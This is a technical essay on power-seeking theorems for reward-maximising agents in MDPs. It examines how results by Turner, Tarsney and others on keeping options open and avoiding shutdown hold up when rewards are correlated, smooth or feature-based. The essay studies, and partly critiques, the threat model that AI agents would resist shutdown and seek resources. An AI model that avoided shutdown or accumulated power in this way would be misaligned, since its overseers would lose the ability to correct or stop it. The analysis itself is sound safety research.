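# Power-seeking when rewards are smooth, correlated or sparse across states

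## What the original theorems assume about goals

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an ideal agent behaves across many possible goals. They formalise an older claim, instrumental convergence, which says that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue a few of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with so many goals. Stephen Omohundro put forward this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In AI safety, it supports the worry that a system might resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a goal about shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), showing that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

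The original theorems make claims about "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" has a meaning only given some way of weighing them. Turner and colleagues first drew each state's reward independently of the others, and later counted every way of reshuffling a goal's rewards among the states. Neither procedure typically produces simple goals. Under a simple goal, similar states usually earn similar rewards, or reward depends on a few features of the state, or nearly every state earns nothing. Whether such goals also favour keeping options open depends on where the proofs use independence or reshuffling.

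### States, rewards and visits

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A goal in this theory is only a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The agent collects that number at each time step it spends in the state.

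A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 shifts most of the weight from the next step or two to the distant future. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, because every action there leads back to it. Modellers use terminal states to represent shutdown, or "game over" in a video game.

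Most of the mathematics uses the discounted visit distribution, which does not include rewards. For a given starting state and policy, it lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit at time t counting as γ^t. The value of the policy is f · R, the sum of each state's entry in the visit distribution f multiplied by that state's reward. The environment determines which visit distributions are available, and the goal determines which of these is best. An "option" in the theorems is one of the available visit distributions, so it covers a whole journey and its timing, not just a destination.

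A small fork will serve as the example throughout. The agent stands at a start state and can go left or right. Left leads to a hall with reward h, and from there to a terminal state A with reward a. Right leads to another hall, with reward k, and from there the agent can choose between terminal states B and C, with rewards b and c. The left-hand path visits the start once, the hall γ times in discounted terms, and A a total of γ²/(1 − γ) times. Drop the start state's reward, which the agent collects either way, and rescale. Going left is then worth

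(1 − γ)h + γa

and going right is worth

(1 − γ)k + γ max(b, c).

### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues describe the agent's goal as uncertain, with a probability distribution D over reward functions, and define two quantities from it. The first, which they write in capitals as POWER, belongs to a state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the current state's reward, because the agent collects it whatever it does next, and so it reflects no control over the future. The factor in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1.

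Suppose each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The left hall leads to one terminal state, so its POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. The right hall leads to two, and the agent can choose the better one, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. With n terminal states one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before. POWER here measures an agent's average ability to do well by its own goal, and does not include power over other people.

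The other quantity, optimality probability, is the probability, over D, that some optimal policy takes a given action in a given state. At the fork, with the same uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the rewards in the halls hardly matter, and A, B and C are equally likely to carry the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability about 2/3. With γ close to 0, almost nothing but the rewards in the halls matters, and the probability falls to about 1/2. At γ = 1/2, the two values above give a probability of 37/60, or about 62 per cent.

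In the far-sighted case, both quantities happen to equal 2/3 because the reward distribution is uniform. The POWER of the right hall depends on the shape of the distribution, but the optimality probability is 2/3 whenever the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same numbers arise for a far-sighted agent in the first of three rooms joined in a row by one-way doors. Waiting there keeps all three rooms available, but with probability 2/3 the best room is one of the other two, and then the agent should move on at once. Results about optimal actions therefore need their own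 proofs, separate from theorems about POWER.

### From independent rewards to orbits

Turner posted the first version of the paper in December 2019. Until June 2021 the theorems assumed IID rewards, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption Turner and colleagues could prove strict inequalities, and sometimes exact fractions. Their illustration was a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which the agent can come to rest in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are IID and the agent is far-sighted enough, each of these states is equally likely to be the best, so 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown. If there were more states where the agent could come to rest, the fraction would be closer to 1.

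The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which makes the eleven states interchangeable and reduces the rest to counting. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, writing of IID reward that "without this assumption we could not prove much of interest". They pointed out that a sufficiently tailored distribution over goals can make any action look generally useful. They suspected, but had not yet proved, that plausible goals would still favour power-seeking, because a switched-off agent cannot clean rooms, make coffee or develop vaccines.

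The published paper replaces the assumption with a comparison. Permuting a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states, and all the reward functions this can produce form its orbit. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to one of six states and 0 to the rest has an orbit of six members, one for each state that could get the reward. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit. Each member comes from applying one permutation to every reward function in the distribution.

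Turner and colleagues then define "most" precisely. One quantity is at least as great as another for most distributions when, in every distribution's orbit, at least as many members make the first strictly greater as make it strictly smaller. Ties count for neither side. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a recent restatement of the theorems, calls the model "orbital" because of this use of orbits.

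The change extended the theorems to every distribution, including very lopsided ones, but weakened what they establish about any single distribution. Under IID rewards, Turner and colleagues could conclude that the distribution in question makes going right more probable. An orbit theorem allows a distribution to favour going left, however strongly, provided that enough of its reshufflings favour going right. If reshuffling leaves a distribution unchanged, its orbit contains only itself, so the orbit theorem has to hold for that distribution directly. This is the case for IID rewards and also for exchangeable rewards, which may be correlated as long as relabelling the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

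### The swap at the fork

The proof of the orbit results rests on one idea, and the fork contains all of it. Take any reward function under which going left is strictly better:

(1 − γ)h + γa > (1 − γ)k + γ max(b, c).

Swapping the rewards of the two halls, and those of A and B, turns a goal that favours left into one that favours right. The rewards of C and the start stay the same. Going right is now worth (1 − γ)h + γ max(a, c), which is at least what going left was worth before. Going left is now worth (1 − γ)k + γb, which is at most what going right was worth before.

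Making the same exchange twice restores the original goal, so the exchange never turns two different left-favouring goals into the same right-favouring one. Each left-favouring goal in an orbit therefore has its own right-favouring counterpart, and every orbit contains at least as many right-favouring goals as left-favouring ones. The same argument applies to distributions, with optimality probabilities in place of values.

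The exchange does not turn every goal that favours going right into one that favours going left. For example, the goal that gives reward 1 to C and 0 to everything else favours right, and the exchange leaves it unchanged because C has no counterpart on the left. Goals that depend on C are why more goals favour right than left. Of the six goals that reward a single state, three favour right (B, C or the right hall), two favour left (A or the left hall), and one favours neither (the start state, which the agent leaves and never returns to).

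When the branches are more unequal, more swaps become available. A far-sighted agent can ignore the halls, and then swapping A with either B or C turns a goal that ranks A strictly best into one that favours going right. The two swaps yield different goals, so going right is optimal for at least two-thirds of the goals in every orbit.

Turner and colleagues left open whether extra symmetries of this sort strengthen the tendency in general. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) concluded that they do. They returned to a toy environment from the earlier paper, in which the agent can shut down or enter one of two small rooms, and can stay put in three places outside shutdown. The earlier theorem guaranteed that at least half of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown when the agent maximises average reward. Turner and Tadepalli raised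 the guarantee to three-quarters. For a game as large as Pac-Man, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately. This figure is a conjecture, and it refers to reward functions that can assign any number to any state.

The swap uses a match between two parts of the environment and the rule that a goal and its swapped partner count equally. It does not use independence, the size of the rewards, or how likely a goal is.

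### The option-preservation theorems

The published results differ in how close a match they demand and in how much patience they assume.

Under Proposition 6.6, one state has at least as much POWER as another if the visit distributions available from it include a relabelled copy of those available from the other. The relabelling must swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged. The result holds at every discount rate, for most reward distributions with bounded rewards. In the fork, the right hall therefore has at least as much POWER as the left hall for most such distributions.

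Proposition 6.9 compares actions rather than states. If the journeys open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then for most distributions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, again at every discount rate. The proposition also requires that no third action at the same state gives access to the places where these two lead. Otherwise the agent might get the benefits of a branch by another route, which would make the comparison meaningless.

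These conditions are demanding, because the copy has to match in timing as well as in shape. Without the left hall, A would be one step from the start while B and C would still be two steps away, and the right side would no longer contain a copy of the left. An agent that went left would collect A's reward from the first step onwards, while an agent that went right would always visit more than one state after the start.

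Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem because it concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, and a finite detour doesn't change that average. Only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state. If one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither shares states with the patterns outside the two sets, then for most distributions the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in the larger set. The fork without its left hall meets this condition because it has one resting place on the left and two on the right.

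Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to individual states where an agent can remain forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for most distributions the average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in any particular one of them. The agent may still pass through an ordinary state without staying there. For example, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will tend not to, but it may well cross the room. Shutdown is a terminal state with no exit, so an agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

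Randomness can remove the match even here. In a version of Pac-Man where a ghost always moves at random, running into a ghost leads with certainty to one final screen, while staying alive leads to a probability distribution over final screens because the ghost's final position is random. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a random one, so the theorem does not apply to this game, although survival may still be the better choice under a great many goals. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so an environment that fails them may still show the tendency.

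The theorems are also limited by their model, in which the environment is finite, the agent observes its state fully, and its policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. The philosopher David Thorstad adds, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that a preference for open options and against shutdown is much weaker than a drive to take power from humanity, and that inferring the second from the first requires a separate argument.

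### Equal counting and simple goals

An orbit theorem counts every permutation of a reward function equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real goals may not be distributed that way. They write that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the theorem's conditions hold. They note that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to identify the members of an orbit that create no bad incentives.

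Thorstad takes the same point further, under the name "designer neutrality". He argues that the theorems describe what might happen if nobody exercised any judgement in designing an agent, and that they show at most that designers should exercise some. The claim that choosing a safe reward function is difficult would need its own argument. This objection is fair, but it makes the issue depend on designers' competence, and equal counting is doubtful for a separate reason. Any process that produces simple goals more often than complicated ones, whether or not good intentions guide it, will heavily favour some members of an orbit over others.

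Even in a small world, patternless goals vastly outnumber simple ones. On a ten-by-ten grid, one simple goal gives reward 1 to every cell in the western half and 0 to every cell in the eastern half. Its orbit contains every way of choosing which 50 of the 100 cells get reward 1, which comes to about 10^29 reward functions. Nearly all of them look random. In the original, 10 of the 180 pairs of neighbouring cells have different rewards; in a random member of the orbit, about 91 do. Whatever language one uses to describe the reward functions, fewer than one in a million has a description of 75 bits or less, because there aren't enough short descriptions. An orbit theorem counts each of these reward functions equally, whether it is scrambled or as simple as the original.

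The swap argument has a gap when applied to simple goals. It pairs each goal that favours the smaller branch with a partner that favours the larger one, but the partner may not be simple. A smooth reward function can stop being smooth after the swap, and a reward that depends on only a few features of the state can come to depend on others. If the class of goals under study excludes such partners, the pairing doesn't show which branch most goals in that class favour.

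Rearranging rewards sometimes adds little to a goal's description. Swapping the rewards of two cells in the grid adds about 12 bits, which name the two cells. A rule that merely prefers shorter descriptions would leave the new goal with some of the old goal's weight, but a rule that requires smoothness might leave it with none.

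## What can be proved without independence

The early proofs used independence for two purposes. It made the states interchangeable, so a proof could count them. When each reward could take any value in a range, independence also made every combination of high and low rewards possible, so for any extra option, some goals would need it. Two weaker assumptions can replace it, with exchangeability making the states interchangeable and full support keeping every combination of rewards possible. Both allow strongly correlated rewards, so much of the theory still holds without independence. However, smooth goals usually violate exchangeability, and goals that depend on a few features usually violate both assumptions, so it matters which one a given proof uses.

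### Three separate assumptions

A distribution over reward functions is exchangeable if relabelling the states leaves it unchanged. Each reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per state. A distribution has full support if it gives positive probability to every region with positive volume within the range that rewards can take.

Independence alone guarantees neither property. Independent rewards can have different averages in different states, which breaks exchangeability. Each reward can also be set to 0 or 1 by its own coin toss, so that no reward takes a value in between.

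| How the rewards arise | Independent | Exchangeable | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate uniform draw for each state | yes | yes | yes |
| One Gaussian draw shared by all states, plus a separate Gaussian draw for each | no | yes | yes |
| One state, picked at random, gets 1 and the rest get 0 | no | yes | no |
| Separate Gaussian draws with different averages | yes | no | yes |
| Jointly Gaussian rewards, more correlated between nearby states | no | no | yes |
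| A randomly weighted sum of a few features | no | usually not | no |

A shared draw correlates the rewards because a high value raises all of them together, but it favours no state over any other. Correlation breaks exchangeability only when it is uneven. Gaussian rewards with the same mean and variance can be unevenly correlated only if there are at least three states, because two states have only one correlation between them and swapping the states doesn't change it. The entry for nearby states assumes that no state's reward is an exact combination of the others'.

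### Orbits with one member

An exchangeable distribution is the only member of its orbit, so the orbit theorems apply to it directly, and the larger branch is at least as likely to be optimal as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues drew this conclusion for IID rewards, but their argument uses only the size of the orbit, so it also covers correlated exchangeable rewards.

Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a stronger bound when several swaps are available. Let p be the probability of drawing a goal that strictly favours the smaller branch. Suppose that n permutations each turn all such goals into goals that don't favour it, and that no two permutations produce the same goal. The n resulting sets of goals are disjoint from one another and from the original set, and each has probability p because relabelling the states does not change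 the distribution. The probabilities of all n + 1 sets sum to at most 1, so p is at most 1/(n + 1), and the larger branch is optimal with probability at least n/(n + 1). Turner stated the result for IID rewards, but the proof uses only their invariance under relabelling.

The far-sighted fork has two such swaps, A with B and A with C. Going right is therefore optimal with probability at least 2/3 under any exchangeable distribution, however large the component that the rewards share. In Russell and Norvig's grid world, shutdown can be swapped with any of ten other resting places, so the figure of 10/11 also still holds as a lower bound. A shared component reduces how much the agent gains from having a second option without making it prefer one less often.

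This argument does not help with smooth rewards. Suppose the rewards in a row of ten cells are jointly Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the correlation between two cells falls steadily with distance. Of the 3,628,800 ways to relabel the cells, only two, leaving the row as it is and reversing it, preserve this distribution, so its orbit has 1,814,400 members. In every member except the original, some pair of non-neighbouring cells is more strongly correlated than some neighbouring pair. Turner and colleagues compare an orbit theorem to a vote among the members of the orbit. The smooth distribution is only one member, so the theorem can hold even if that distribution is in the minority.

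Some results for exchangeable reward distributions also hold for distributions close to them. Turner proved that an action's probability of being optimal differs between two reward distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. At the far-sighted fork, going right is therefore more likely to be optimal than going left under any distribution whose total variation distance from an exchangeable one is less than 1/6.

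Very smooth rewards are much further from exchangeable than that. When rewards are very smooth, the first of three cells in a row almost certainly has a reward closer to the second's than to the third's. Under exchangeable rewards, the probability of this is at most 1/2, because swapping the second and third cells reverses the comparison. The distance between the two distributions is therefore close to 1/2 or greater, and the bound guarantees nothing about which way the agent will go.

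### Goals drawn in ignorance

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) developed a theory of instrumental convergence that does not assume independence. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, made up of choices and chance events, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. Unlike an agent in an MDP, it receives no rewards along the way.

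Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can still obtain some set of lotteries. The agent may randomise between strategies, so any mixture of two lotteries in this set is also in the set. The set is therefore convex, and the proofs depend on this.

Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution is symmetric (exchangeable), regular (it has full support) and almost surely non-uniform (there is zero probability that every outcome has the same utility). These conditions are meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals. An observer who knows nothing about those goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another or to rule out any utility function, and a system indifferent between all outcomes hardly counts as an agent. Tarsney declines to assume that the utilities are independent,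 since ignorance doesn't justify that assumption.

The results concern an agent that chooses between two positions and breaks ties with a fair coin. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. It is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the requirement must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Four propositions apply these standards to four definitions of "more powerful".

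### Extra options that cost nothing

Proposition 1 covers inclusion, where one position offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Suppose one door leads to B and another leads to a choice between B and C. No goal makes the second door worse, since the agent can always pick B. Inclusion is therefore weakly convergent under any distribution.

To show that it is also strictly convergent, Tarsney treats lotteries as points in space. The smaller set is convex and the extra lottery lies outside it, so a flat surface can separate the two. A utility function that increases across this surface toward the extra lottery ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. If it does so by a margin of δ, changing every outcome's utility by less than δ/2 cannot reverse the ranking. So the larger set is strictly better under a whole region of goals, and full support gives that region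 positive probability. Every other goal produces a tie. If q is the probability of a strict preference, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1/2 + q/2. In the example with two doors, if B and C never tie and each is equally likely to be better, the agent takes the second door with probability 3/4.

This proof does not need symmetry because it never swaps one outcome for another. It applies to smooth rewards, to rewards with different averages and to any pattern of correlation, as long as the distribution has full support. If B and C are jointly Gaussian with the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.99, the agent still takes the second door three quarters of the time, although it usually gains very little from this. However, full support guarantees only that q is above zero, so if C is almost always worse than B, the agent will choose the second door barely more than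 half the time.

Proposition 2 requires a stronger condition, which Tarsney calls interiority. Every lottery in the smaller set must lie in the interior of the larger one, so the agent could take any lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect, by making an agent slightly better at whatever it tries to do.

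The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is possible for every goal under which some outcomes are better than others, so interiority is absolutely convergent. The result requires only non-uniformity, not symmetry or full support. It would hold even if the observer knew exactly which goal the agent had.

Tarsney uses these two propositions to support some familiar claims about instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens if it does nothing. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival adds options without removing any. Free information also adds options, because an agent can ignore what it learns. An agent offered an interior advantage will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to obtain it, whatever its goal.

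The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary. Still, they show that correlation does not undermine the usefulness of power when an agent gains options without losing any. The more serious limitation, which Tarsney also acknowledges, is that real choices are rarely like this, since most actions open some possibilities and close others.

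Shutdown may not take this form. Suppose an agent cares whether it complied with a request to switch off. If it refused and then sat idle, it would not reach the outcome "complied", so survival would no longer offer everything that shutdown does. The agent would again face a fork where each branch leads to outcomes that the other can't reach.

### Branches with no outcomes in common

At such a fork, full support without symmetry does not imply that an agent will usually choose the branch with more outcomes. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, with a mean of 5 for A and 0 for B and C. Every combination of rewards remains possible, yet a far-sighted agent would go left in more than 999 of 1,000 draws. Proving that the agent usually favours the branch with more outcomes therefore requires some reason to treat A as comparable to B or C.

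Proposition 3 relies on symmetry instead of independence. One position is more powerful than another if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's full set. Under a symmetric distribution, a set of lotteries and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better option. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less likely to contain the better option, so the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. This is the swap argument applied to lotteries instead of visit distributions, and it holds under any correlation that is symmetric across outcomes.

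The convergence is only weak, even under full support. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus an extra one. But the extra lottery only moves more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so the agents who choose it are those who prefer outcome 2, and they would have gone down without it. Agents who prefer outcome 1 go up. The two groups are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely than going up.

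Extra options therefore have to attract agents who would otherwise have chosen differently. At the original fork, C attracts any agent whose goal ranks C above A and A above B. Proposition 4 gives a general condition under which this happens, called permuted interiority, which requires the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the larger set.

Let L be the smaller set, L′ its relabelled copy and M the larger set. Proposition 1 covers the case where M contains L. By symmetry, a random goal is as likely to rank L above L′ as the reverse. Suppose a goal that ranks L above L′ is gradually blended into one that ranks L′ above L. At some point the two sets tie, and because L′ lies in M's interior, M contains a lottery that is better than any in L or L′. Just before that point, there must be goals that rank M above L and L above L′. Full support gives these goals positive probability, so a random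 goal is more likely to rank M above L than the reverse, and permuted interiority is strictly convergent.

Choosing the larger set is not absolutely convergent. Suppose the smaller set is a single lottery with an 80 per cent chance of outcome 1, and the larger set is a small disc of lotteries that each give outcome 2 a chance of about 80 per cent. An agent that values only outcome 1 will choose the smaller set.

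Smooth rewards can have full support, so Proposition 1 can still apply to them. Proposition 2 also applies. Propositions 3 and 4 do not, because the correlations between smooth rewards depend on which outcomes are close together. The probability that a smooth goal favours the larger of two disjoint branches therefore has to be calculated.

### Rewards without full support

Proposition 1 may not apply when reward depends on only a few features. Suppose that each of 100 states has a temperature and a brightness, and that reward is a weighted sum of the two, with random weights. All the resulting reward functions lie on a two-dimensional plane in the 100-dimensional space of reward functions, so the distribution lacks full support. Proposition 1 relies on a region of reward functions for which the extra option is strictly better, and the plane may miss that region.

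If B and C have the same temperature and brightness, they always have the same reward. A door that leads to both is worth as much as a door that leads only to B, so the agent picks between the doors with equal probability. Indifference can also arise when no two states are alike. If C is halfway between B and another state, D, on both features, its reward is always the average of theirs. C's reward can never be higher than both, so adding C to a choice between B and D doesn't make that choice more valuable under any goal of this kind.

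Free options still never make a position less attractive to the agent, because the weak part of Proposition 1 holds for any distribution. Proposition 2 also holds, as long as the features and weights do not give every outcome the same reward. But an additional outcome is no longer guaranteed to make a position more attractive, so a position with a thousand near-identical outcomes may be worth no more to this agent than a position with one.

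### Where independent distributions disagree

Even when rewards are independent across states, the probability that a journey is optimal can depend on the distribution from which each reward is drawn. Turner describes an environment where three journeys from a starting state are worth considering. If each state's reward is an independent coin toss between 0 and 1, the journeys are optimal with probabilities 10/24, 7/24 and 7/24. If each reward is instead an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the first journey is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6, which falls from 1/2 towards 1/3 as the agent becomes more patient. The first journey is the most likely to be optimal under both distributions.

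The order can also reverse. Suppose a far-sighted agent can go left and alternate forever between two rooms, or go right and stay in a single room. It should go left if the average reward of the two rooms exceeds the reward of the single room. Draw each reward independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which produces many small rewards and a few large ones. A draw exceeds a level t with probability exp(−t), so if the two rooms on the left have rewards x and y, the single room is better with probability exp(−(x+y)/2), which is exp(−x/2) times exp(−y/2). Each factor has expected value 2/3, and x and y are independent, so the single room is better with probability 4/9 and going left is optimal with probability 5/9.

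Suppose each room instead gives a penalty drawn from the same distribution. Every comparison reverses, so going left is optimal with probability only 4/9. The environment is the same, and the rewards are still independent and identically distributed. Only the shape of their distribution has changed: it now has rare large losses instead of rare large gains.

None of the theorems rules this out, because neither branch contains a relabelled copy of the other. A measure of power can still rank every pair of positions, but Tarsney proves in a fifth proposition that every such ranking wrongly predicts which position the agent is more likely to choose under at least one distribution that meets the three conditions.

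## Rewards that depend on features or on histories

Designers rarely choose a reward for each state separately. A Pac-Man player earns points for eating dots, a football-playing program for scoring touchdowns, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. In each case, a short rule based on something a program can measure determines which states earn reward. Turner worked out which parts of the orbit theorems still hold when reward can depend only on a list of the state's features.

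The simplest feature-based reward is linear. Each state s has a vector of features f(s), and its reward is w · f(s), the weighted sum of those features. A goal is then a list of weights, and its orbit contains every reassignment of those weights among the features. A world with a trillion states may have only ten features, which leaves far fewer goals to count. The tendency to preserve options can strengthen, weaken or vanish, depending on how the features sort the outcomes.

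### Shapes in a gridworld

Turner's first example has six states. From the start, the agent can go left into one hall or right into another, and it can stay in either hall forever. From the left hall it can also move to a triangle and stay there. From the right hall it can move to a circle or a star. The agent maximises average reward, so only its final state matters. There are two possible final states on the left and three on the right.

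If every state can have any reward, the orbit theorem guarantees that going right is optimal for at least half of every orbit. It guarantees no more because only one complete copy of the left-hand pair fits among the three resting places on the right. When the five rewards all differ, counting directly shows that going right is optimal for 3/5 of the orbit, because each resting place is the best one equally often.

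Suppose reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with weight t for the triangle, c for the circle and s for the star. The halls have no shape and earn nothing. Going left is worth the larger of 0 and t, and going right is worth the largest of 0, c and s. If left is strictly better, t must be positive and larger than both c and s. Swapping t with either c or s then makes right better. There are two such swaps, as at the far-sighted fork, so the guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

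This share includes ties. An agent whose three weights are all negative will stay in a hall, and it doesn't matter which. If the weights are independent draws from one continuous distribution symmetric around zero, right is strictly better with probability 14/24, left is strictly better with probability 7/24, and the two tie with probability 3/24.

Part of the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from a sharper bound, since the true share without features was already 3/5. The rest comes from the shape features, which make the halls identical. When each state had its own reward, either hall could be the best state. Making the halls identical removes one candidate from each side, which changes the ratio from 3:2 to 2:1.

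Other features have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can end up in any of 1,000 states if it survives, but in only one if it dies. With a separate reward for each state, the goals that favour survival may outnumber those that favour death by 1,000 to 1. If reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, a goal consists of two weights, and exchanging them reverses the agent's preference, so the ratio falls to 1 to 1. The dead state can still be swapped with any of the 1,000 living ones, but every swap exchanges the same two weights.

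If the 1,000 living states instead fall into ten rooms, with one weight for each room and one for death, the ratio is 10 to 1. When features only sort states into categories like this, the ratio depends on the number of categories each branch can reach, not the number of states in each category.

### Two conditions for carrying the theorems over

To apply an orbit theorem to features, a swap of states has to correspond to a swap of feature labels. Turner states this as a requirement that two operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. In the shapes world, take the triangle state, replace it with the circle state, and read off the features. The result is a 1 for "circle" and 0 elsewhere. Reading off the triangle's features first and then exchanging the labels "triangle" and "circle" gives the same vector. In symbols, if φ permutes the states and ψ permutes the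 feature labels, the condition is

f(φ(s)) = ψ(f(s)).

If this condition holds for every state, a symmetry of the environment becomes a symmetry of the features, and the usual argument applies with feature vectors in place of states. For a single swap, it is enough for the condition to hold on the smaller branch, because the proof only requires a copy of that branch's feature vectors to appear on the larger one.

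Coordinates can satisfy this weaker requirement. If the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical position, the reward at (x, y) is w₁x + w₂y. In one of Turner's grids, going up from (0, 0) leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and cells beyond it. Whenever the weights make going up strictly better, exchanging w₁ and w₂ swaps the rewards at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which makes going right strictly better. At least half of every orbit therefore makes going right optimal.

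The argument fails on a second grid, where going left leads to (−1, 0) and then to (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The agent can stop at either cell on its chosen side. The branches are mirror images, so the two sides would tie if every state had a separate reward. But exchanging the labels x and y cannot turn {(−1, 0), (−1, −1)} into {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, because that requires a change of sign. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left, and if both are 1, it goes right. Exchanging two equal weights changes nothing, so the agent makes the same choice throughout each of these orbits.

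Although the theorem fails here, the grid need not favour either side. Comparing the best cell on each side shows that the agent goes left exactly when 2w₁ + w₂ is negative. This happens half the time if any list of weights is as likely as its negative, and never if both weights are always positive. The theorem doesn't determine how often the agent goes left because it relies on counting permutations of the weights, while the answer depends on their signs.

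The other condition concerns the goals that someone might actually specify, which Turner calls the plausible goals. He allows them to be any set. The swap argument still works if, whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller branch, the swapped goal is also plausible. Plausible goals that favour the larger branch or are indifferent don't need a plausible swapped version, so this condition is weaker than requiring every permutation of every goal to be plausible.

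*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, gives a formal version that counts only the members of an orbit that lie in the permitted set. Suppose n permutations each turn every permitted goal that favours the smaller branch into a permitted goal that favours the larger one, and no two of them ever produce the same goal. Then the larger branch is at least as good as the smaller one for at least n/(n + 1) of the permitted goals in each orbit. The alive-or-dead feature violates the requirement that the permutations produce different goals for any n above 1.

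Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, illustrates closure. At the end of an episode, the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the items it holds. The permitted weights are positive and all different, and they remain so after any exchange. The first room offers only a key, and three more rooms also offer a sword. If the agent stays in the first room, it must value a key above a sword, so exchanging those two weights gives it a reason to leave. This argument understates the incentive to leave, because the agent can also finish with both items. A key and a sword are worth more than a key alone, so an optimal agent would leave under every permitted weighting.

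Closure fails easily when designers share a preference. In the shapes world, suppose every designer gives the triangle the largest weight, and that weight is positive. Every plausible goal then favours the branch with fewer shapes, and none of the swapped goals is plausible.

Even when a set is closed, the theorem is only about the number of goals. A probability also depends on how likely the swapped goals are. Under exchangeable rewards, the probability that a goal strictly favours the smaller branch is at most 1/(n + 1). If each of the n swaps instead produces goals at least c times as likely as the originals, the same argument gives a bound of 1/(1 + nc). In the shapes world n is 2, so if swapped goals are only a tenth as likely as the originals, the bound rises from 1/3 to 5/6. A closed set therefore doesn't rule out a high probability that the goal favours the smaller branch.

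### Resources with negative weights

Turner used the strategy game StarCraft II to show how much an agent's expected behavior can depend on which reward weights are plausible. The agent trains against a fixed opponent, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If any weight is positive, Turner expects training to produce an agent that gathers as much of that resource as possible, which requires it to stay in the game. If every weight is negative, the agent should learn to discard its resources and collect no more, after which it has no reason to avoid losing. If every weight is zero, the agent learns nothing from training and soon loses to any reasonable opponent.

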